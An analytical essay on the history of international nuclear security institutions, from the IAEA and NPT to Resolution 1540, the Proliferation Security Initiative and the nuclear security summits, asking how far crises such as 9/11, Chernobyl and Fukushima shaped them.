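The UN General Assembly set up a committee in December 1996 to draft treaties on terrorist bombings and nuclear terrorism. Russia introduced a 20-article draft of the nuclear treaty in February 1998 to fill gaps in the 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which was of little use once a terrorist attack was under way. The eventual convention covers attacks on reactors and the use of radioactive material to kill or injure people. It also covers threats, attempts and accomplices. Members must either prosecute suspects or extradite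 them.

Talks on the nuclear terrorism treaty had stalled before September 2001, according to Datan's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005). Inside Justice's *UN Adopts Nuclear Terrorism Treaty* reports that Cuba and Pakistan had proposed amendments on the use of nuclear weapons by governments and armed forces, while Cuba and the United States disagreed about peaceful uses. The attacks did not settle either dispute. The committee adopted the text only on 1 April 2005. Australia explained that Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and the United States had agreed to withdraw their amendments, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee Adopts Draft Nuclear Terrorism Convention* (2005). The treaty avoids the main dispute by stating that it does not address whether states may lawfully use nuclear weapons.

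The expert work on the physical protection convention also began before the attacks. The 1980 convention required governments to protect civilian nuclear material during international transport, but not in domestic storage sites or laboratories. The IAEA's Board first discussed an amendment conference in September 1997, according to NTI's *History and Development of CPPNM* (2022). The IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2006) reports that the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, convened experts in 1999, and that on 23 May 2001 they found "a clear need" for stronger protection and recommended drafting an amendment.

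Even after the attacks, governments took nearly four years to agree on the amendment. Four days of talks in Vienna in December 2001 ended without agreement, as Alex Wagner reported in *Arms Control Today*. The drafting group finished in March 2003 with some issues still open. Austria and 24 other governments proposed a text in July 2004, and a conference adopted the amendment on 8 July 2005. It requires members to protect civilian material and facilities against theft and sabotage, and to search quickly for anything stolen. It leaves each government entirely responsible for its own guards and rules, creates no inspectors, and excludes military stocks, which contain most of the world's weapons-usable material.

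The IAEA had offered training in physical protection since the early 1970s. In the 1990s its members became worried about smuggling, especially from the former Soviet Union. Anita Nilsson, who headed the agency's office for this work, writes that the Board approved a first set of activities in March 1995 and that a dedicated programme followed in 1997. The IAEA reported to members on these activities in *Measures to Improve the Security of Nuclear Materials and Other Radioactive Materials* (2001), dated 14 August, four weeks before the attacks.

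That September, the agency's members approved a larger set of activities for 2002–03, but the attacks soon made these plans look too small. The staff reviewed all the agency's work against nuclear terrorism and reported to the Board in November. In March 2002 the Board approved in principle a plan covering eight areas, including guarding sites, detecting smuggling and securing radioactive sources such as those used in hospitals and factories.

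The plan was expected to cost $12 million a year, and the agency proposed a further $20 million a year for urgent improvements at nuclear facilities. The Board created a Nuclear Security Fund for voluntary contributions. By September the agency had received about $8 million in contributions and pledges (IAEA, 2002), less than the plan needed for its first year. Voluntary funding let governments act without reopening the agency's regular budget, but it made the programme dependent on donors' continued interest.

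### Four new forums

On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which required every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime and set up a committee to monitor what governments did. The Council had previously used its binding powers mainly to deal with particular countries or conflicts. Resolution 1540 later applied the same method to weapons of mass destruction. Datan reports that Britain circulated a paper within the European Union in early 2003 that drew lessons from the 2001 committee and suggested a similar one on proliferation.

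Some of the wording also came from principles for keeping such weapons and materials from terrorists, which the G8 group of large industrial countries issued at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2002. Richard Cupitt, the State Department's coordinator for Resolution 1540, compares the two texts in *Capstone and mortar*, an article in the journal 1540 Compass published ten years after the Council's vote. The resolution repeats parts of five of the six principles, including the duties to account for material, guard it and control borders and exports. France, Russia, Britain and the United States had therefore already accepted much of the language. China, the only permanent member of the Council outside the G8, was the last of the five to agree to the draft.

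President George W. Bush asked the UN Security Council for a resolution in September 2003, and it adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004. The resolution requires all governments to refuse to help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw those groups' attempts to get them, and to control the relevant materials. It sets no penalties for governments that fail to comply. A committee collects governments' reports and matches requests for help with offers.

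The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), which Bush announced in Kraków on 31 May 2003, deals with cargoes already in transit. By September, eleven countries had published its principles. Participants agree to search suspect ships in their own waters, make suspect aircraft land for inspection, and stop smugglers from using their ports. NTI's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* describes it as a voluntary partnership with no treaty or permanent staff. The PSI gives its members no new right to stop a foreign ship on the high seas, so they still need the consent of the country whose flag it flies, or another basis in existing law.

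In July 2006 Bush and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, announced the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism. Its members endorsed voluntary principles and then practised together, for example by testing how police and scientists would deal with a smuggled radioactive source. The initiative had no permanent staff either.

President Barack Obama called the first nuclear security summit in Washington in April 2010. Others followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Leaders were expected to arrive with something to announce, such as a ratified treaty or the removal of highly enriched uranium from a research reactor. Ukraine, for instance, promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium and had done so by the 2012 summit. The attacks explain the summits' agenda better than their timing, since the summits began more than eight years later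 and depended heavily on Obama's own interest in the subject.

### Khan, North Korea and the *So San*

Abdul Qadeer Khan led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His suppliers included private businesses in several countries, and a workshop in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities intercepted some of these parts aboard the *BBC China*. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004.

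General accounts often attribute Resolution 1540 to both Khan and the 2001 attacks. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, for example, names both as the Council's motives. The two explanations are easy to confuse because the resolution defines a non-state actor as anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which covers a dealer like Khan as well as a terrorist.

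The dates suggest that the resolution owed more to the attacks than to the exposure of Khan's network. The Kananaskis principles appeared about twenty months before Khan's confession and already mentioned brokering, the kind of middleman's trade he became notorious for. Their title refers to terrorists and "those that harbour them". Cupitt concludes that the exposure of Khan's network helped build support for the resolution but did not supply its main ideas.

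But American officials knew about Khan before the public did. According to Cupitt, the United States apparently began giving Pakistan information about his activities as early as August 2003, a month before Bush's speech to the UN. Secret knowledge of the network could have influenced the American proposal. It is less likely to explain why France and Russia accepted similar language in 2002, when the attacks were still recent.

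Khan's exposure probably had more effect on the final negotiations. Bush repeated his call for a resolution a week after the confession, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Approves Resolution to Curb Spread of Illicit Arms* reports that the revelations added urgency. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, resisted until the last moment but voted in favour. The Madrid train bombings in March 2004 added further pressure, so Khan's exposure only partly explains the last votes.

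The revelations had a clearer influence on export controls. In the same February speech, Bush asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country without a working plant. This would have ended legal sales to countries like Khan's customers, but it had little to do with terrorists, who were unlikely to try to buy an enrichment plant. The group agreed on tighter rules for these exports only in 2011, when it chose a list of conditions instead of Bush's ban.

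The interception of the freighter *So San* was a more immediate trigger for the PSI. On 9 December 2002, a Spanish frigate stopped the ship in the Arabian Sea and found 15 North Korean short-range missiles under sacks of cement. The United States let the cargo continue to Yemen, which had bought the missiles, because international law did not forbid the sale (Ahlström 2005, *The Proliferation Security Initiative*).

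The ship also fits into a longer dispute with North Korea. Ron Huisken, an Australian strategic analyst, doubts that the *So San* was chosen by accident, since American officials had confronted North Korea about uranium enrichment only two months earlier. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. Huisken thinks the crisis may have turned the PSI from an option into an official American initiative.

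Interdiction was already American policy when the *So San* was intercepted. A White House strategy published that week listed it as a way to fight the spread of these weapons. The interception showed that a navy could find such a cargo, but that finding it might not be enough. The 2001 attacks made Washington more alarmed about who might eventually buy the weapons, but North Korea's trade is still the more direct explanation for an initiative about ships.

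### Why the response scattered

After 1991, governments could give most of the work on undeclared nuclear programmes to the IAEA because the problem fell within its existing task. The 2001 attacks raised fears about stolen material, sabotage, smuggling and the financing of all three, but they did not expose a comparable failure in nuclear inspections.

The NPT was a poor tool against most of these, because a terrorist group is not a party to the treaty and would not declare its material to an inspector. The IAEA could advise on locks and alarms, but it couldn't prosecute a smuggler or board a ship. Police forces, customs services, navies and finance ministries had the necessary powers, and they already worked through different international channels. The response would probably have been somewhat scattered even if every government had wanted a single one.

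Negotiations on new treaties were also in trouble, for reasons only partly related to terrorism. Many governments without nuclear weapons shared Brazil's objection to new duties, and they grew more distrustful when the United States withdrew from a treaty on missile defences in 2002. Datan adds that talks on a treaty about material for weapons had been stuck for years. This deadlock helped persuade governments that the Security Council should act, even those uneasy about it making general laws.

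Speed also mattered. The PSI's founders agreed on principles about three months after Bush announced it, and the Council adopted Resolution 1540 seven months after his request. The amendment to the physical protection convention took more than four years from the experts' recommendation to its adoption. Scoop's *UNSC Resolution 1540* (2004) quotes an American official explaining that Washington did not think it had time for negotiations lasting "many months or years".

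That urgency suited an American administration that already preferred small groups of willing partners. The first Bush administration had worked through the Council and the IAEA against Iraq in 1991, but after 2001 the second used whichever forum seemed likely to produce the quickest result. The United States could have put more effort into the two treaties, but neither would have given it the early naval cooperation it wanted.

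The quicker methods still required compromises. Many governments objected that fifteen states should not write laws for the other UN members. The sponsors consulted widely outside the Council and added references to disarmament. Datan finds that the word "interdict" had been dropped from the drafts by late March 2004, which removed the most obvious link to the PSI and won over China. A version discussed only by the Council's five permanent members might have been stricter, but fewer countries would have wanted to carry it out.

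The IAEA also took part in the response. Solingen and Wan judge that the proliferation shocks of the 2000s, unlike those of the 1990s, led only to operational adjustments within the agency. That is fair for safeguards, since inspectors gained no new legal powers comparable to those in the Additional Protocol. But nuclear security grew from a small programme into a permanent part of the agency's work. Governments accepted this because the agency gave advice only when they asked for it.

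### What lasted and what lapsed

The amendment to the physical protection convention entered into force on 8 May 2016, almost eleven years after its adoption. Two-thirds of the convention's members had to ratify it, and the number of ratifications required kept rising as more countries joined the convention. Wagner counted 69 members in December 2001, and there were about 150 by 2016. The United States had supported the change since the 1990s but did not ratify it until 2015 because Congress was slow to pass the necessary laws.

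Most ratifications of the amendment came after the first nuclear security summit, and the last one needed for it to take effect came a week after the final summit ended. The summits created no legal duties of their own, but they probably helped bring the older amendment's duties into force. World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* reported that 50 members of the convention had still not joined the amendment. In 2025 NTI was still listing a regional workshop to encourage more countries to join.

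The IAEA still runs its security programme under successive plans and still relies on voluntary contributions for a large share of the funding. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention entered into force in July 2007 and now has more than 120 members. The Council set up the 1540 committee for two years but has repeatedly extended its mandate, most recently to November 2032. The reports the committee receives are a weak measure of success. A commentary in 1540 Compass found that few covered all the required controls, and that 54 states had open requests for help nearly a decade after the resolution.

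The summits ended in 2016. Russia had refused to attend the last one, and the organisers handed the unfinished work to the UN, the IAEA and other bodies. A contact group of interested governments now meets from time to time, without the presidents and prime ministers whose presence had pressed officials to deliver. The Global Initiative depended on cooperation between its two chairs, the United States and Russia. It suspended its activities in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

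The PSI was just as informal, yet it survived and grew to 112 members. Each member searches ships and planes under its own laws, so the initiative needs few joint decisions and a quarrel between two governments does not stop the others from acting. This independence also makes the initiative's results hard to judge, because governments rarely explain which interceptions would have happened without it.

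### The four questions answered

The two treaty projects and the IAEA's security work clearly began before the attacks. The terrorism convention had a complete draft by 1998, and the experts on physical protection had recommended an amendment less than four months before the attacks. In September 2001 there was no comparable proposal for a Council resolution requiring every country to adopt controls on these weapons. The PSI, the Global Initiative and the summits came from later decisions, although they used familiar tools such as cargo searches and voluntary pledges.

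The attacks raised the priority of nuclear security more than they changed positions on the treaties. They brought money to the IAEA within months and led the Security Council to set general rules for all states in Resolution 1373. Old disagreements over the two treaties continued for several years. Khan's exposure helped complete the negotiations on Resolution 1540, and North Korea had more to do with the PSI.

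The resulting institutions ranged in form from a resolution binding every UN member to a partnership without staff. Almost all left enforcement to national governments. Their tasks overlapped, since both Resolution 1540 and the amended convention require governments to protect nuclear material.

Without the attacks, the physical protection amendment would probably have come by about 2010, and the terrorism convention might have followed once the disputes over armed forces had eased. The IAEA would have continued its security programme on a smaller budget. The United States might still have created something like the PSI because of North Korea's missile sales. Resolution 1540 is the least likely to have appeared, even after Khan's exposure, because it relied on a kind of lawmaking the Council began to use only after the attacks.

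## Bodies without a shock, and shocks without a body

People who call the nuclear institutions crisis-driven usually point to India's nuclear test, Chernobyl, Iraq and the 2001 attacks. All four shocks had real effects, mostly by speeding up existing ideas or making governments willing to accept them. A fair test of the claim must also include institutions that look planned and shocks after which governments built very little.

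### The IAEA

Scientists asked for international control of nuclear weapons before the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, to which Chesterman traces the IAEA. According to David Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, a group of physicists from the American bomb project pressed in June 1945 for an international agreement or agency to prevent the bomb's further use. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's statute and worked there until 1981, and the agency shared the cost of his book, so it is an insider's account.

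The bombings were the most violent shock in nuclear history, and the UN responded within six months. In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution created a UN Atomic Energy Commission. The United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan that June, added punishments that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union wanted existing bombs destroyed before controls were worked out. The commission gave up in 1949, after some 200 sessions, without reaching an agreement.

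Goldschmidt (1977) points out in *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that governments adopted the IAEA's statute more than ten years after the idea of international control first appeared. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. She writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that several of the people involved thought they couldn't stop it anyway.

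A Soviet test on 12 August 1953, which American officials believed was a hydrogen bomb, is a better candidate. It probably made President Eisenhower's speech of 8 December more urgent, but the work behind the speech had begun in April 1952, when the State Department appointed a panel under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The panel wanted the government to tell Americans the truth about the arms race and to seek limits on both sides' arsenals. Early drafts of the speech were so bleak that Eisenhower's staff needed something hopeful to add. American companies were also afraid of losing nuclear customers to British and Canadian competitors. In September 1953 Eisenhower took up the idea of a common pool of nuclear material, to which the nuclear powers would contribute for peaceful use, and in the speech he proposed an agency to run it.

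The test also cannot explain the three years of bargaining that followed. The Soviet Union at first dismissed the proposal, so the United States began drafting with a small group of allies and uranium producers. The Soviet Union agreed to join the talks in July 1955, as relations improved after Stalin's death. Nilsson lists it among the twelve countries that presented the final draft in October 1956. Eighty-one countries adopted the statute that month, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957.

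The IAEA was deliberately designed, but the design suited 1953 better than 1957, when the agency opened. According to Fischer's *Looking back*, it had no early prospect of carrying out any of the four tasks Eisenhower had in mind. The superpowers would not hand over enough nuclear material to slow the arms race. The agency was also supposed to distribute scarce uranium, but there was now a glut. It had no safeguards system and nothing to inspect, and a UN conference in 1955 had already published most of the technical secrets it was meant to share. The staff turned to technical assistance and the use of radioisotopes, neither of which the statute mentioned. They carried out their first safeguards inspection only in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway.

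Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, compares the agency's safeguards with the plans of the 1940s. American analysts had considered inspecting national nuclear programmes and firmly rejected the idea as too weak. Governments later settled for such a system because they would not give up more sovereignty, and some of the predicted weaknesses appeared. After the Gulf War, governments revived parts of the plans from almost fifty years earlier, including wider access for inspectors.

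### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The central idea of the NPT predates every event that general accounts name as its cause. Ireland submitted its first resolution on the subject to the General Assembly in October 1958, before the first French test in 1960, the Cuban missile crisis and the first Chinese test. Fischer notes that the Soviet Union had proposed reports and inspections rather like those of the NPT even earlier, in June 1947, except that they would have covered the United States and the Soviet Union too. The United States and its allies thought them inadequate.

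China's test in October 1964 nevertheless affected American policy. President Lyndon Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former defence official, which advised him in January 1965 to make a non-proliferation treaty a priority. Both superpowers presented drafts later that year. Those who attribute the treaty to China can fairly point out that the proposal had made little progress before the test.

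But the two drafts were incompatible, mainly because of West Germany. The United States was considering a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several allies, and the Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that let West Germans share control of nuclear weapons. The superpowers settled the issue in late 1966, after the United States had given up on the fleet. China's test had nothing to do with that concession. Much of the remaining argument was about inspections and what countries without nuclear weapons would get in return for forgoing them. *The Road to Prohibition* (Egeland 2017), an Oxford thesis on disarmament diplomacy, reports that these countries cared more about disarmament than the US secretary of state had expected.

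The NPT looks more like a tipping point than a response to a shock. Concern had grown with each new nuclear power, and China's test probably brought the treaty forward by a year or two. The superpowers would probably have agreed on something similar by the early 1970s even without the test, because they had shared an interest in keeping the bomb from other countries since the early 1960s.

### The test-ban organisation

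In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share earthquake recordings to detect underground nuclear explosions. These explosions produce a different pattern of waves from most earthquakes. Countries were not close to agreeing on a complete test ban, and for the next seventeen years the experts could not know whether anyone would use their work. They held worldwide trials anyway in 1984 and 1991, and began a third in 1995.

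When governments finally started negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in January 1994, they had a tested method for the seismic part of its monitoring network. They added sensors for sound waves in the sea and air, and for radioactive particles. The treaty provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories, run by an organisation in Vienna. That organisation had the longest technical preparation of all the nuclear institutions.

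Two events might count as the shock behind the test ban. The first is the end of the Cold War, which made testing less useful to the superpowers. Moscow suspended its tests in 1991 and Washington in 1992. This was a major change, but it took several years and exposed no particular gap in the rules. The second event was more sudden. In June 1995 France announced a new series of tests in the Pacific, causing protests around the world. In August France said it would accept a ban on explosions of any size, and the United States took the same position a day later. The protests may well have made the ban stricter, but negotiations had already been under way for eighteen months.

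Diplomatic pressure explains their start better. Egeland writes that at the 1990 NPT review conference, non-aligned countries refused compromise wording on nuclear tests. The NPT's original 25-year term was about to run out, and the nuclear powers wanted to make the treaty permanent. Other members agreed in May 1995, in a bargain that included a promise to finish the test ban by 1996, a deadline that no disaster had prompted.

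The treaty is still not in force because the United States and several other countries that must ratify it have not done so. Twenty years of preparation solved the technical problem of detecting explosions but could not make these governments join.

### The Brazilian–Argentine agency

Brazil and Argentina both had secret enrichment programmes in the early 1980s, and neither belonged to the NPT. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The two countries brought in the IAEA through a further agreement that December.

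The rapprochement had started long before. The two countries signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, while both were under military rule. Their first civilian presidents set up a joint working group on nuclear policy in November 1985, and later visited each other's enrichment plants. In November 1990 their successors announced a common system of accounting and inspection.

Civilian leaders in both countries wanted to control their armed forces' projects and to trade more with each other, and these motives explain the agency well enough without a shock. The exposure of Brazil's secret military programme is a possible shock, but it came nine months after the presidents had set up their working group. In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* reported that the air force had dug a deep shaft at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, which looked suitable for a nuclear test. President Fernando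 Collor closed the shaft in front of cameras in September 1990, two months before the joint announcement, as part of a policy he had already chosen.

The two governments signed the agreement on 18 July 1991, the same day that the IAEA's Board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement. But the presidents had announced the system eight months earlier, before the Gulf War began, so matching institutions to shocks by date would wrongly suggest that Iraq had frightened South America into accepting inspections.

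### Two accidents in 1957

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym, in the Urals, contaminating thousands of square kilometres. Eleven days later a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. The authorities poured away milk from farms across some 500 square kilometres. The IAEA was holding its first General Conference in Vienna at the time of the fire, yet neither accident led to an international treaty or body.

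Kyshtym could hardly have prompted a new international body, because the Soviet government kept it secret and did not officially acknowledge it until 1989. It therefore didn't meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which includes officials and the public learning of the event at almost the same time. The Windscale fire was public, but the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suppressed the full report of the inquiry because he was trying to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States and did not want Congress to doubt British competence. Britain did create a national inspectorate for civil reactors soon afterwards. Internationally, the closest thing to a result is the IAEA's 1959 plan for helping members after a radiation accident, but the dates alone can't show that Windscale prompted it.

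Both plants made material for weapons, which gave each government a strong reason to keep outsiders away. Chernobyl was a civilian power station, and its fallout reached countries whose own instruments detected it.

### The tests of 1998

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 and 30 May. This was arguably a bigger shock to non-proliferation than India's 1974 test, since two hostile neighbours now openly had the bomb. On 6 June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172, which condemned the tests, demanded that both countries stop their weapons programmes, and urged other governments not to sell them anything that could help those programmes. Both countries reacted angrily and kept their weapons. The Council created no new committee or inspectorate.

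The difference from 1974 is probably in what other governments could do. India had made its first device with a foreign reactor, so exporters could tighten their own rules without Indian consent. By 1998 the exporters already had those rules, and India and Pakistan could build weapons without much further help. The remaining gap was that neither country belonged to the NPT, which they could join only by disarming, unless every other member agreed to change the definition of a nuclear-weapon state. Several governments imposed sanctions instead, but the United States lifted most of its sanctions in late 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

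### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan, and the fuel in three reactors melted. It was the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl. That September the IAEA's members endorsed an entirely voluntary action plan, which asked governments to check their plants against extreme natural hazards and invite more expert reviews.

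In 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required countries to design new plants to prevent large radioactive releases, and to bring old plants towards the same standard. Members met in Vienna in February 2015 to decide on it. The United States and Russia were among those opposed, and American officials argued that ratification would take many years and leave members under different rules in the meantime. Members instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which restated the Swiss aims as principles without legal force.

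Fukushima complicates the claim about shocks because several of the conditions that had helped in 1986 were present again: a severe and very public accident, an agency to do the work, and a draft text. But the duties of 1986 cost little, since they mostly required governments to communicate with one another, whereas the Swiss amendment might have forced the owners of old reactors to pay for major alterations. A shock seems to make governments much more willing to accept an inexpensive duty than an expensive one.

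The accident did have smaller effects. Power companies made peer reviews by their own association, WANO, more frequent. In January 2015, Japan joined a 1997 treaty on compensation for nuclear damage, which gave the treaty enough support to enter into force that April. As with Chernobyl, governments found it easiest to adopt a text written before the accident.

### Selection on the outcome

A list of institutions with the shock that preceded each one can't show that shocks produce institutions. Social scientists call the mistake selection on the outcome, because the author chooses cases by the result that needs explaining. Suppose that twenty alarming events occur and governments create something after five of them. A historian who starts from the five institutions will find a shock behind every one, although three-quarters of the shocks led to nothing. The comparison needs all four kinds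 of case:

| | Governments created or strengthened an institution | Governments created little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| After a shock | NSG, Chernobyl conventions, Additional Protocol, Resolution 1540 | Kyshtym and Windscale, the 1998 tests, mostly Fukushima |
| Without a clear shock | NPT, test-ban organisation, ABACC | Most ordinary years |

The popular account takes its evidence only from the top left cell, where a shock was followed by a new institution. The bottom right cell, where there was neither, matters too, because shocks are important only if new institutions are more likely after them than in ordinary years. That cell is the hardest to fill, since few people write histories of years in which governments did nothing.

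A rough calculation shows how easy it is to find a shock for any founding date. Take fourteen alarms:

- Weapons and tests: Hiroshima (1945), the first Soviet test (1949), the fallout from Bikini (1954), the Cuban missile crisis (1962), and the tests by China (1964), India (1974), India and Pakistan (1998) and North Korea (2006).
- Accidents: Windscale (1957), Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011).
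- Other events: the Iraqi discovery (1991) and the attacks of 2001.

If each of these can explain any institution founded in the same calendar year or the next five, together they cover 66 of the 72 years from 1945 to 2016. An institution founded in a random year would then have a 92 per cent chance of having such an explanation. The method also misses real connections. Iraq was the main reason for the Additional Protocol, but the protocol dates from 1997, one of the six uncovered years.

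### Fifty institutions and four shocks

Even on a generous count, the four famous shocks account for less than a third of the growth in nuclear institutions. The total has risen from a handful in the early 1970s to more than fifty, an increase of at least 45 if the handful was five. Fourteen of these additions can be credited to the shocks: the NSG after India's test, three treaties and WANO after Chernobyl, UNSCOM and the Additional Protocol after Iraq, and seven measures after the 2001 attacks. Three of those seven were already under way before the attacks, and excluding them lowers the share to about a quarter.

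These figures are approximate. The total includes regional nuclear-weapon-free zones and bilateral arms treaties, and some of the fourteen might not count as separate institutions. The total also gives a small partnership the same weight as the NPT. Popular accounts link ten of the twenty-one main institutions since the 1950s to the four shocks, a much larger share. Shocks may have produced more of the important institutions, or institutions with a dramatic origin may be easier to remember.

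Defenders of the claim could reply that one shock can start a chain. India's test led to the NSG, whose restrictions annoyed developing countries, and their resentment influenced later negotiations. This is plausible, but most of the growth would then come from governments reacting to earlier institutions, and the shock would explain only the first step.

### Crises of legitimacy

Kjølv Egeland's thesis offers a different explanation for one part of the system, the disarmament forums and treaties. Egeland asks why governments keep adding to these institutions when no country has ever dismantled a warhead as a direct result of multilateral negotiations. He finds three waves of expansion, in 1975–78, 1991–99 and 2013–17, and attributes them to crises of legitimacy, when many governments stopped seeing the nuclear order as fair.

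Countries without nuclear weapons can tolerate the NPT's unequal terms as long as they believe the five recognised nuclear powers intend to disarm. When they lose that belief, the treaty begins to look like a permanent ranking of states, and they demand new forums or rules that give them an equal voice. The new institutions restore some confidence until disappointment builds again. In this account, these countries seek recognition as equals more than physical safety. Egeland points out that non-aligned countries have usually criticised the five recognised powers more than the unrecognised ones, whose bombs are just as dangerous.

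He lists 27 institutional changes from 1969 to 2017, and 25 of them fall within the three waves, which cover only 18 of the 49 years. None of the 27 dates from 1974, 1986, 1998 or 2001. The first wave began with the 1975 NPT review conference, and he places India's 1974 test in the quiet period before it.

The clustering is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who draws waves around groups of changes will find most of the changes inside them. Egeland reduces this problem by also using signs of crisis other than new institutions. His entries vary in importance, from the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons to the admission of new members to the Geneva disarmament conference. The second wave also coincides with the end of the Cold War, which made many kinds of agreement easier.

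Egeland's account covers disarmament but leaves out reactor safety and most export controls, so it does not conflict with the explanation of the Chernobyl treaties. But it shows that a large group of nuclear institutions grew out of resentment that built slowly. Shocks may have contributed indirectly, since he notes that tougher non-proliferation measures added to some countries' sense of injustice.

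### The version that survives

ABACC was created without a shock, which is enough to refute the strong version of the claim, that no nuclear body would exist without one. The test-ban organisation is nearly as clear an exception.

The weak version, that shocks determined when most major additions were made, is doubtful. A shock clearly set or advanced the date of seven of the twenty-one main institutions: the NSG, the 1986 conventions, WANO, the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's security plan, the PSI and Resolution 1540. Four more are plausible candidates: the UN radiation committee, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Treaty of Tlatelolco and the programme to secure former Soviet weapons. Even with all four, the total is eleven, a bare majority.

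The claim that nuclear institutions were built crisis by crisis is strongest for reactor safety, inspections, export controls and nuclear security. Fischer observed that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance in good times and accepted a larger role for it after failures. The claim is much weaker for the founding of the IAEA and the NPT, on which those later reforms depended. A defensible version is that shocks often determine when governments strengthen an existing system, especially if someone has already drafted the change and it does not cost much.

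## What a set of institutions built this way is like

A set of institutions can grow without a plan and still be orderly, if each new body takes on a job that nobody was doing. But a new body may also repeat an older one's work or contradict its rules, which lets governments pick whichever rules suit them. Both have happened to some extent with the nuclear institutions.

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject. They describe its order in terms of hierarchy, where some bodies accept another's right to make the rules, and differentiation, where the bodies do different jobs. Many regime complexes also have a focal institution, the body or treaty towards which the others orient themselves. In the nuclear case, this is the NPT together with the IAEA.

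Scholars disagree about what happens as such a set of institutions grows. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist at Cambridge, argued in 2023 that the nuclear institutions started out fairly well ordered and became more fragmented as governments responded to successive shocks. Others have found that overlapping institutions tend to divide the work among themselves, even when nobody tells them to.

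### How one workaround leads to the next

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's argument runs as follows:

1. A shock exposes a gap in the rules, and the usual limits on change relax for a while.
2. Governments try to adapt the existing bodies, but some of these can't adapt, because a few members block the change or because important states are outside.
3. Dissatisfied governments take the matter to another forum or create a new one.
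4. The new forum's rules compete with the old ones, and the focal institution loses authority.
5. At the next shock, governments have more places to go and less reason to compromise in any of them, so reforming the focal institution is harder.

This is a reactive sequence, the form of path dependence in which each response provokes the next. The responses gradually weaken the original arrangement, unlike the QWERTY keyboard, which became more entrenched with every new typist.

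Part of the damage is that governments find it harder to make package deals. In a single forum, negotiators can combine several issues so that every side gets something. When the issues are split among forums with different members, each part of the package needs separate approval, and one refusal can undo the whole deal.

The process can also go the other way. If governments update the focal institution after a shock, its authority grows and they have less reason to look elsewhere. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni expects fragmentation under three conditions:

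- The focal institution is weak, because its procedures are too rigid or it leaves out states that matter.
- Its officials or judges have little freedom to adapt the rules or settle disputes themselves.
- The main governments want different things.

By this measure the NPT is weak despite its 191 parties. Four nuclear-armed states are outside it, and it can't admit India as a nuclear power because its list of recognised nuclear powers is fixed.

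### From 1974 to the ban treaty

In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's account, the nuclear institutions rarely interfered with each other before 1974. Regional treaties covered different parts of the world, test bans covered different environments, and the IAEA carried out the NPT's checks. She then follows the system through three periods, each beginning with a shock.

| Period | Shock | Changes in existing bodies | Where else governments turned |
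|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–89 | India's test | The IAEA set up an expert panel on safeguards | Exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) |
| 1990–99 | End of the Cold War, followed by the discovery in Iraq | The IAEA gained the Additional Protocol; members made the NPT permanent | Exporters added dual-use controls through the NSG |
| 2000–20 | North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT, the Khan network, fear of nuclear terrorism | Few changes to safeguards | The Proliferation Security Initiative, Resolution 1540, stricter NSG rules and the 2017 ban treaty |

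Many countries without nuclear weapons thought the suppliers' refusals violated their right to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV of the NPT, and this was the main grievance throughout. These countries had little nuclear equipment to export, so they couldn't respond by forming a suppliers' club of their own. They could only withhold their consent in forums where it was required, a tactic Eilstrup-Sangiovanni calls blocking.

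Blocking worked in 1995, when the nuclear powers wanted to make the NPT permanent. The countries without nuclear weapons obtained promises on disarmament, a test ban and a treaty to end the production of fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for weapons. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni considers this the last big bargain within the NPT. They gave up much of their leverage when they agreed to a permanent treaty.

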